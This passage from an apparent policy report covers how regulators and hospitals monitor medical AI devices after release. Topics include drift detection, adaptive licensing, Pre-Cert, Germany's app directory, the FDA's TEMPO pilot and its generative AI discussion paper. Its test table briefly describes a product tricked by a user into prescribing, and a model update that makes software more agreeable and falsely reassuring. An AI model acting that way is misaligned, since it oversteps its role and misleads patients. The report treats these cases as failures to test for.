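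If confirming the cause and removing the software took another six months after detection, the hospital would need outcomes for about 70% of its patients to stay within the limit. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. This suggests that the process can be slow, although an open recall does not prove that anyone was still using the faulty version. Among the devices that Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorisation to recall was 15 months, and a quarter of the recalls took about three years or more, but these figures exclude faults that nobody found.

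### Detecting drift

Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. For example, a company might develop a diabetes tool on obese younger men, and clinics might then use it for older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so a prediction that was right for a certain kind of patient becomes wrong.

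Hospitals can detect many covariate shifts quickly because they don't need to know patients' outcomes. Each month they can compare patients' ages, the makes of scanner and the amount of missing data with those in the original tests. They can also count how many patients the software flags.

However, counting flags can miss a serious problem. If the software in the example has a specificity of 95%, it flags about 33 of the 500 patients each month, most of them healthy. If a new scanner makes it flag 60, the hospital will notice at once. But if the software's sensitivity drops from 85% to 75%, the number of flags falls only from 33 to 32.

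To find that kind of decline, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, which it can plot as they arrive on a cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control. For a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, a suitable rule adds four points for each case the software misses and subtracts one for each case it finds, keeping the total at or above zero. Each case changes the score by an average of −0.25 points at 85% sensitivity, so the total stays low, and by +0.25 points at 75%, so it keeps climbing. The hospital investigates when the total passes a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

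Some outcomes take too long to appear for this to work. A cancer that the software missed at screening may not cause symptoms for two years. Specialists can instead re-read a sample of recent scans, including some that the software cleared. Only about two in 100 randomly chosen scans would show the disease, so it is more efficient to include extra scans with borderline scores and adjust the results for that selection. But the specialists may miss some of the same cancers as the software. The hospital can also compare software versions over equal follow-up periods, for example by counting the cancers diagnosed within six months of a clear result. This gives an early warning about fast-growing cancers but not about slow ones.

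Effective treatment distorts monitoring as well as retraining. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care, and staff prevent half of those cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so 80% of the alerts look false instead of 60%. If staff start ignoring the alert, 40 patients deteriorate and the alert looks more accurate. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could switch off a useful alert or fail to notice that one had stopped helping patients.

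A randomly chosen hold-out group would solve this too, because its outcomes show both how accurate the alert is and whether it helps. The hospital could also estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. That works only if its records capture why doctors treated some patients and not others, and the records often don't.

### Who should do the monitoring

In September 2025 the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public which measures and data they use to track how AI-enabled devices perform in practice, what triggers a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance declines. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It was not guidance and proposed no new rules.

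More than 100 replies arrived by the December deadline. Device companies mostly argued that existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's point that companies must already collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. MedTech Dive reported that the association also suggested locked models may not need monitoring after release. Neither argument deals with the main difficulty, which is that complaints reveal only the errors users notice, and a locked model can become less accurate when patients or scanners change.

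The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring. It said that outsiders cannot easily find flaws in "black box" models and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. It also asked the FDA to exempt decision support that falls outside the device definition, although the Epic Sepsis Model performed badly without FDA review. In a proposal similar to the AI100 panel's, it suggested that companies that submitted detailed monitoring plans could cover more uses of their software with fewer 510(k) applications.

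Manufacturers know the software but often don't know what happened to the patients. Hospitals have more of that information but may not have anyone to analyse it. Each can reasonably say the other is better placed to do part of the work, so a rule that gives the whole job to either is unlikely to succeed. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) recommended sharing data between institutions, checking continuously for drift and keeping records of each version. Patients asked for measures that companies seldom collect, such as extra appointments and distress caused by wrong results.

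Among American hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% evaluated them, according to MedTech Dive. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after installation, but only 58% did so for most or all of their models. Another 18% of respondents didn't know. About half the hospitals that received the survey answered it, and they could count anything from a full study of missed diagnoses to a quick look at the number of alerts as evaluation or monitoring.

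Hospitals' use of AI has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 54% used some form of AI for clinical decision support. Hospitals that could monitor a few predictive models may struggle to monitor a much larger number of AI tools.

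The FDA has taken a first step towards shared monitoring by contracting ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. ECRI announced the contract in December 2026 (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin after recruitment, the full results can't appear before spring 2028.

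ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also asked who has the authority to act on a problem. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), a hospital needs to decide in advance who can override the software, who can suspend it across a unit and who can declare it safe to use again. Without those decisions, a hospital that detects a decline after nine months could spend several more months arguing about who can act.

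### How far regulators can rely on it now

Reporting is reasonably good at revealing failures that users can see, such as an emergency alert that never arrives or an obviously wrong glucose reading. It is not yet a dependable replacement for evidence before approval when the problem is a gradual loss of accuracy. The FDA seems to agree. In April 2026 it refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review, and gave the limits of postmarket monitoring as one reason.

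The case for faster approval is stronger for software whose errors can be detected soon after release. With a stroke or sepsis alert, doctors usually know the diagnosis within days, and much of the evidence is in the records of the hospital that used the software. A group of hospitals could detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity within the 1.6-year limit, with time left to withdraw the product. Cancer screening outcomes may take two years to appear, and the company may have replaced the software by then.

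Even for a stroke alert, somebody has to collect the outcomes, and a company has little reason to look for missed cases that nobody has complained about. In exchange for faster approval, the FDA could require a plan that specifies whose outcomes the company will collect, how large a decline it must be able to detect and who will stop the software if it finds one. Under the agency's TEMPO pilot, some digital health products already reach patients earlier, subject to monitoring requirements.

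## Earlier access in exchange for evidence from use

TEMPO is one of several schemes that let patients use a product before the evidence for it is complete. They share a basic design. The company shows that the product is reasonably safe and might help. The regulator or insurer allows it for certain patients or in certain settings, and the company collects data on how those patients do. The product then either gains full approval or loses its special status.

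Based on the figures in the three-policy example, a scheme would have about 1.6 years to collect the data, interpret them and remove a harmful product.

### Adaptive licensing of drugs

The idea comes from drug regulation. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues proposed adaptive licensing. They objected that ordinary licensing treats a drug as experimental one day and proven the next. Volunteers take the drug in closely monitored trials before licensing, but afterwards doctors prescribe it to far more people, and researchers learn little about most of them.

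Under adaptive licensing, a regulator would first license a drug for a small group, such as people with severe disease and no good alternative. It would widen or narrow the licence as evidence arrived, and more of the early users than now would be in a study or register. Some patients would get the drug sooner, but others might get it later, because the first licence would be narrower.

The main objection is that the later studies are often delayed. A company has much less reason to finish a study that could take its product off the market than one that will get it approved. The US accelerated approval programme for drugs has had this problem. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 applications approved this way still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Many of those drugs had been approved fairly recently, but 35 of the 104 applications had a trial past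 its planned completion date.

A bad result may not lead to quick withdrawal either. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and made it simpler to withdraw such approvals.

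Software should be easier to withdraw than a drug, because its maker can often switch it off remotely. But many digital health companies have only one product, and a company that would fail without it may fight withdrawal harder than a large drug maker would.

### Pre-Cert: assessing the company

The FDA tried to speed up access through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot by assessing companies instead of products. The agency announced the pilot in 2017 and chose nine participants, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. It planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of finding and fixing problems. A certified company could have released its lower-risk software without review and its riskier software after a shortened review. In return, the company would have monitored how its products performed in use.

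A well-run company is more likely to notice and correct faults, which is a reasonable argument for trusting it with small changes but a weaker one for trusting a new diagnostic claim. Excellent engineers can build a sepsis alert that works as designed but helps nobody, because the nurses already know about the patients it flags.

The more immediate problem was legal, because Congress had given the FDA power to authorise devices, not companies. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned whether the agency could run such a programme. The FDA tried to test the approach within existing law, using De Novo applications, but its nine volunteer companies submitted few suitable ones. In its final report, in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation.

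Pre-Cert therefore produced no useful evidence on whether certified companies make safer software or whether monitoring would have caught their mistakes.

### Germany: provisional listing

Germany's scheme has processed many more products, but it grants early payment rather than early permission to sell. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps from an official directory, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, must pay for them. An app must have a European CE mark before its manufacturer can apply to have it listed. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices then has three months to decide.

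A company with good evidence of benefit can get its app permanently listed in the directory at once. A company with only preliminary data and a plan for a comparative study can get a provisional listing for 12 months, which the regulator can extend by up to another 12. The benefit can be better health or an improvement in how care works, such as helping patients manage their own illness. If the study doesn't show a benefit in time, the app loses its listing.

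According to the insurers' national association, 68 apps had joined the directory by the end of 2024. Only 12 had shown a benefit when they joined, and the other 56 entered provisionally. Roughly ten apps had been removed by then, unlike in schemes where products almost never leave, and most of the rest had permanent status. Some provisional listings were extended for so long that insurers could pay for two years before learning whether an app worked.

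The company sets its own price for the first year, and the insurers then negotiate a lower one or go to arbitration. First-year prices averaged more than €500, usually for 90 days of use, and an app for multiple sclerosis started at over €2,000. Negotiated prices averaged less than half the first-year average. If 10,000 patients used a €500 app during a year in which it failed to show a benefit, the insurers would have spent €5 million on it. That may still be worthwhile if the same scheme pays for studies of effective apps that nobody would otherwise have tested.

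Confirmation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of the trials compared the app with usual care or a waiting list, so patients knew whether they had it, and many relied on patients' own ratings of their symptoms. People who start using a new app may report feeling better partly because they expect to.

Unlike accelerated approval, the German scheme gives a listing that expires. An app loses its place in the directory unless the company proves it should stay, whereas a drug remains on the market until the regulator proves it should be removed. A company that delays its study therefore gains at most a year. However, an app that leaves the directory keeps its CE mark, so patients can go on using it if they pay for it themselves.

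### TEMPO: early use within a Medicare programme

Under TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA uses enforcement discretion to let participating companies supply devices it has not authorised for the use in question. The device must be for care under ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes instead of the services they deliver (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). The company still needs authorisation to offer the device for that use to anyone outside ACCESS.

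The entry rules are in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The company must be based in the United States, partly so that the FDA can inspect it. The device must be close to ready for use, must not pose a potential for serious risk, and must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. It has to address one of four groups of conditions:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes
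- established ones, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each group. It began accepting short statements of interest on 2 January 2026 and started asking selected applicants for more information in March. It suggests that these applicants send evidence that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and grounds for a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit. They should also propose performance goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan, a way to reduce risks, and a date for applying for ordinary authorisation. Interim reports, for example every six months, would cover harm to patients, new risks and progress against the timetable.

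Companies can ask the FDA to waive the rules for studies of unapproved devices as well as the authorisation requirement. Those rules normally require informed consent and review by an ethics board. Even if the FDA agrees, ACCESS providers must still obtain "enhanced consent" before using a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. But a patient's consent does not replace an independent board's review of whether the study is well designed and its risks acceptable.

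The FDA had chosen four companies by 21 August 2026, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports:

| Company | Product | Use in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Monitoring and guidance for people with metabolic conditions, and help with screening for diabetes and prediabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | AI-assisted management of blood pressure medicines, with a clinician supervising |
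| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | An app for adults with depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medicine |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Cognitive behavioural therapy by phone from an AI voice agent |

FDA (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July. Cadence (2026) announced its selection on 13 August, and MedTech Dive confirmed SonderMind's.

For the two mental health products, "no serious risk" depends heavily on choosing the right patients. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, so someone has to screen these people out and notice if a user's condition changes. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic's agent holds 20-minute sessions with Medicare patients. City AM reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts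 and can take over treatment.

Under the pilot, Limbic also planned to launch its product before the FDA had authorised any device with generative AI through its ordinary process. The launch was planned for 27 August, and in September the agency had still not authorised any such device, according to MedTech Dive.

The pilot is too new to have produced results. On a six-month schedule, Limbic's first interim report would not be due until about the end of February 2027. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

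The data may also be hard to interpret. People are more likely to qualify on a day when their blood pressure is unusually high. Suppose Cadence's patients average 150 systolic on the day they qualify but usually average 145. At the next visit, their average will probably fall by about five points even if the software does nothing. A comparison group would have the same fall, so the difference between the groups would show the software's effect. The FDA's list of suggested information includes goals and a statistical plan but no comparison group. Without one, a company could meet its goals, get paid for good outcomes and still not know whether the product helped.

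The FDA expects participants to use their data to apply for authorisation, but it discusses the timing with each company and has not published a common deadline. Ending a company's participation should be simpler than withdrawing a drug, because the company has no authorisation to revoke. But if an application is late, the FDA has to decide to act, whereas a German listing expires automatically.

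### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked the public whether a similar exchange might suit generative AI, which produces new text, speech or images. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, poses 26 questions and proposes no policy. It states that it is not even draft guidance, does not set expectations for future applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

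Generative AI is difficult to test because a user can type or say almost anything, and the software can answer in many ways. The FDA points out that medicine has the same difficulty with doctors, since nobody watches a trainee treat every possible patient. Instead, examiners test a sample of the trainee's knowledge, senior doctors supervise the first years of practice, and checks continue afterwards.

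Several proposals apply this model to software. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper cites Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The FDA calls its own version a competency-based approach. It would adapt the model to device law, so the company would seek authorisation for a finished product rather than a licence for the software to practise.

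The comparison with doctors is useful but has limits. A person who passes a hard examination can usually also do easier things that it left out, such as noticing that a patient has stopped making sense. A language model that passes may still fail at something no examiner thought to check. Its training data may also have included the questions, a risk the FDA acknowledges for public tests. A fault in a widely used model also affects more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it is present in every clinic that uses the model on the same day.

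### The risk grid

How much evidence a company needs would depend on what the software does and how bad the consequences are if it is wrong. What the software does is graded in four steps: giving information without pointing to any action, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

Consequences range from limited to severe, and they can matter as much as autonomy. Among tools that only give advice, one that suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while one that advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Among tools that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because that treatment can cause fatal bleeding.

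The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it neutral information. Software for patients might rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The agency would also consider how a long conversation could develop, since a chat that begins with general information may end with an instruction.

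Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the standard method of assessing device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. As software becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely. Covington points out that the grid does not show how much evidence each part would require or how its levels relate to the three existing risk classes.

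### UpDoc on the grid

UpDoc, an insulin app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a good test case for the grid, although the agency has not said where the app would fall on it. The app tells patients how much insulin to take but does not deliver it, so it directs an action. An error could have severe consequences, because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. One of the FDA's own examples, advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, ranks high for the same reason.

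The clinician's plan makes a serious error less likely. The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes several limits. By default, a single adjustment cannot change a dose by more than 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. Repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

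These limits still leave room for large changes. Three increases of 20% each could take a patient from 20 units to 34.6, a rise of 73%, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The app allows an increase as often as every three days, so this could happen in nine days. The earlier device that the FDA compared UpDoc with raises doses no more than once a week. More frequent increases may bring blood glucose under control sooner, but they leave less time to notice a problem.

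A fixed formula calculates the dose, so the language model cannot choose a dangerous one itself, but the conversation can still cause harm. If a patient reports a glucose level of 65, which is dangerously low, and the app records 165, the formula will calculate a dose from the wrong number. The FDA knew about the voice and chat features, because the company's summary lists them as key differences from the earlier device.

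UpDoc therefore belongs fairly high on the grid, about halfway along the scale of autonomy. It arguably belongs a step further along, because the app changes doses without a clinician approving each change. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company calls UpDoc the first cleared software with a language model that talks to patients. The law firm expects such tools to keep supporting clinicians rather than make independent treatment decisions, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine.

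### Ten things to test and five ways to confirm them

A company would first benchmark its finished product by running large numbers of standard tests that involve no patients. It would need to test the whole product, not just the underlying language model, because the product's instructions, safeguards and connections to other software also affect how it behaves. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would test those that apply to its product. The right-hand column gives examples of what could go wrong.

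| Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Reassures someone who is having a heart attack, or sends everyone to hospital |
| Staying within its role | Starts prescribing after a user pressures or tricks it |
| Knowing its limits | Gives a confident answer where the evidence is disputed |
| Clinical knowledge | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy to a pregnant patient |
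| Gathering information | Settles on the first plausible diagnosis and stops asking questions |
| Calculation and measurement | Confuses pounds with kilograms when working out a dose |
| Communication | Uses words the patient does not understand |
| Reliability | Changes its advice when the patient rephrases the question |
| Performance across groups | Misunderstands patients with certain accents |
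| Acting as an agent | Ignores an error from another program and carries on |

The first element also counts unnecessary alarm as a failure, so a company cannot get a good safety score with software that tells every patient to go to the emergency department.

Benchmarks can reveal common faults cheaply but are weak evidence about rare ones. If a product handles 1,000 test emergencies without missing any, the true rate of missed emergencies could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that handled 100,000 real emergencies a year would miss about 300.

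A company might then have to confirm the results in conditions closer to ordinary care. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour and patients' exposure to the software:

1. The company runs the software on real records from past patients.
2. The software runs during actual care, but clinicians and patients do not see its output.
3. Actors play patients and talk to the software.
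4. Clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. A prospective study follows people as they use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. For UpDoc, actors with different accents could read out known glucose values, and the company could count how many the app recorded correctly. This would test the conversation well without putting anyone at risk, but it would not show whether patients keep using the app or whether their diabetes improves.

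Many questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. The comparison with a typical clinician is easier to pass if typical care is poor. Graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model.

Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step by not explaining how a company should define the requirements for software whose answers vary. A test's pass mark should come from those requirements. The agency also asks the public how large the studies should be.

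### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and supplies. The supplier may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. An update that makes it more agreeable in ordinary conversation could also make it more likely to reassure a patient who needs help.

A predetermined change control plan covers changes the device maker foresees, but here the maker may not know that anything has changed. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would help. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate fixed versions and notice of updates, and has suggested rerunning a set of tests every night.

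The tests have to be large enough to show when an update has made the software worse. If an update raises the rate of missed emergencies from 1% to 2%, the software will miss about 20 in a set of 1,000 emergencies instead of 10, which is fairly good evidence of a problem. In a set of 100, it will miss about two instead of one, which could easily be chance. A company can run 1,000 stored conversations in a night, so this kind of monitoring could be much faster than waiting for patients' outcomes.

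The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on a model, with information such as its training data, known failures in health care and update policy. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster told MedTech Dive that makers of drug capsules can similarly disclose their ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company. But a supplier that sells mostly to other industries may see little benefit in the extra work, and the FDA refers to the "limited incentive to disclose".

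### More uncertainty before release

The question closest to the AI100 panel's proposal is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about benefit and risk before release if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies build and test clinical decision software, strongly favours earlier access in exchange for evidence from use. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch and before the company has earned anything, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The author made the same proposal to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the cost of these studies to small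 companies is real.

Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence depends on how common the failure is. Suppose clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations a month. If 1% of conversations contain a dangerous error, the reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the first month, assuming they recognise it. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such an error, the chance is about 3% a month. If the system handles 100,000 conversations a month, about ten patients would then receive dangerous advice each month, and the reviewers would probably not see a case for nearly two years.

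Reviewers can often identify bad advice without knowing what happened next, because a recorded conversation contains everything the patient told the software and everything it answered. This is one advantage they have over people who monitor scans. But neither a repeated benchmark nor a transcript shows whether patients are healthier. To find that out, the company needs outcomes and a comparison group, just as it would have before release.

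In its guidance on benefit and risk, the FDA has previously offered earlier access in exchange for evidence from use. But in Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

### What people told the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 comments arrived, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

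Business groups mostly accepted the grid but argued about how the FDA would use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the two scales "a meaningful conceptual advance" but warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products or drive investment abroad. It also asked the FDA to consider how the software fits into clinicians' work and to exclude functions that are not legally devices from the system. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their products. It also called for change control plans and for "sandboxes", in which federal and state regulators would let companies test products under relaxed rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

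Patient advocates and researchers who spoke to MedTech Dive in September, before the deadline, were more concerned about what happens after release. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring and thought current standards were too loose. She said vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience this was "not always happening". Owens considered general chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health, and Generation Patient also wanted more oversight of them. The discussion paper would do little to provide that oversight, because it concerns medical devices and most chatbots are not sold as medical devices.

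Supporters of monitoring therefore disagree about its purpose. Owens wanted more of it because she thinks there is too little now, while Innolitics wants it to replace some of the evidence required before release. The FDA could increase monitoring without reducing the evidence it requires before release.

Companies disagreed on how urgently they need rules. The head of Aidoc said specific guidance would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive feared a patchwork of regulations without leadership from the FDA. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. Until then, decisions on individual products may set precedents, as they did when the FDA accepted the first change control plans years before it issued guidance on them.

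Legal authority may again be an obstacle. Lenz thinks existing law allows the suggestions for testing before release, but that the suggestions for monitoring might require new powers. Pre-Cert ended for lack of legal authority, which Congress eventually granted for change control plans.
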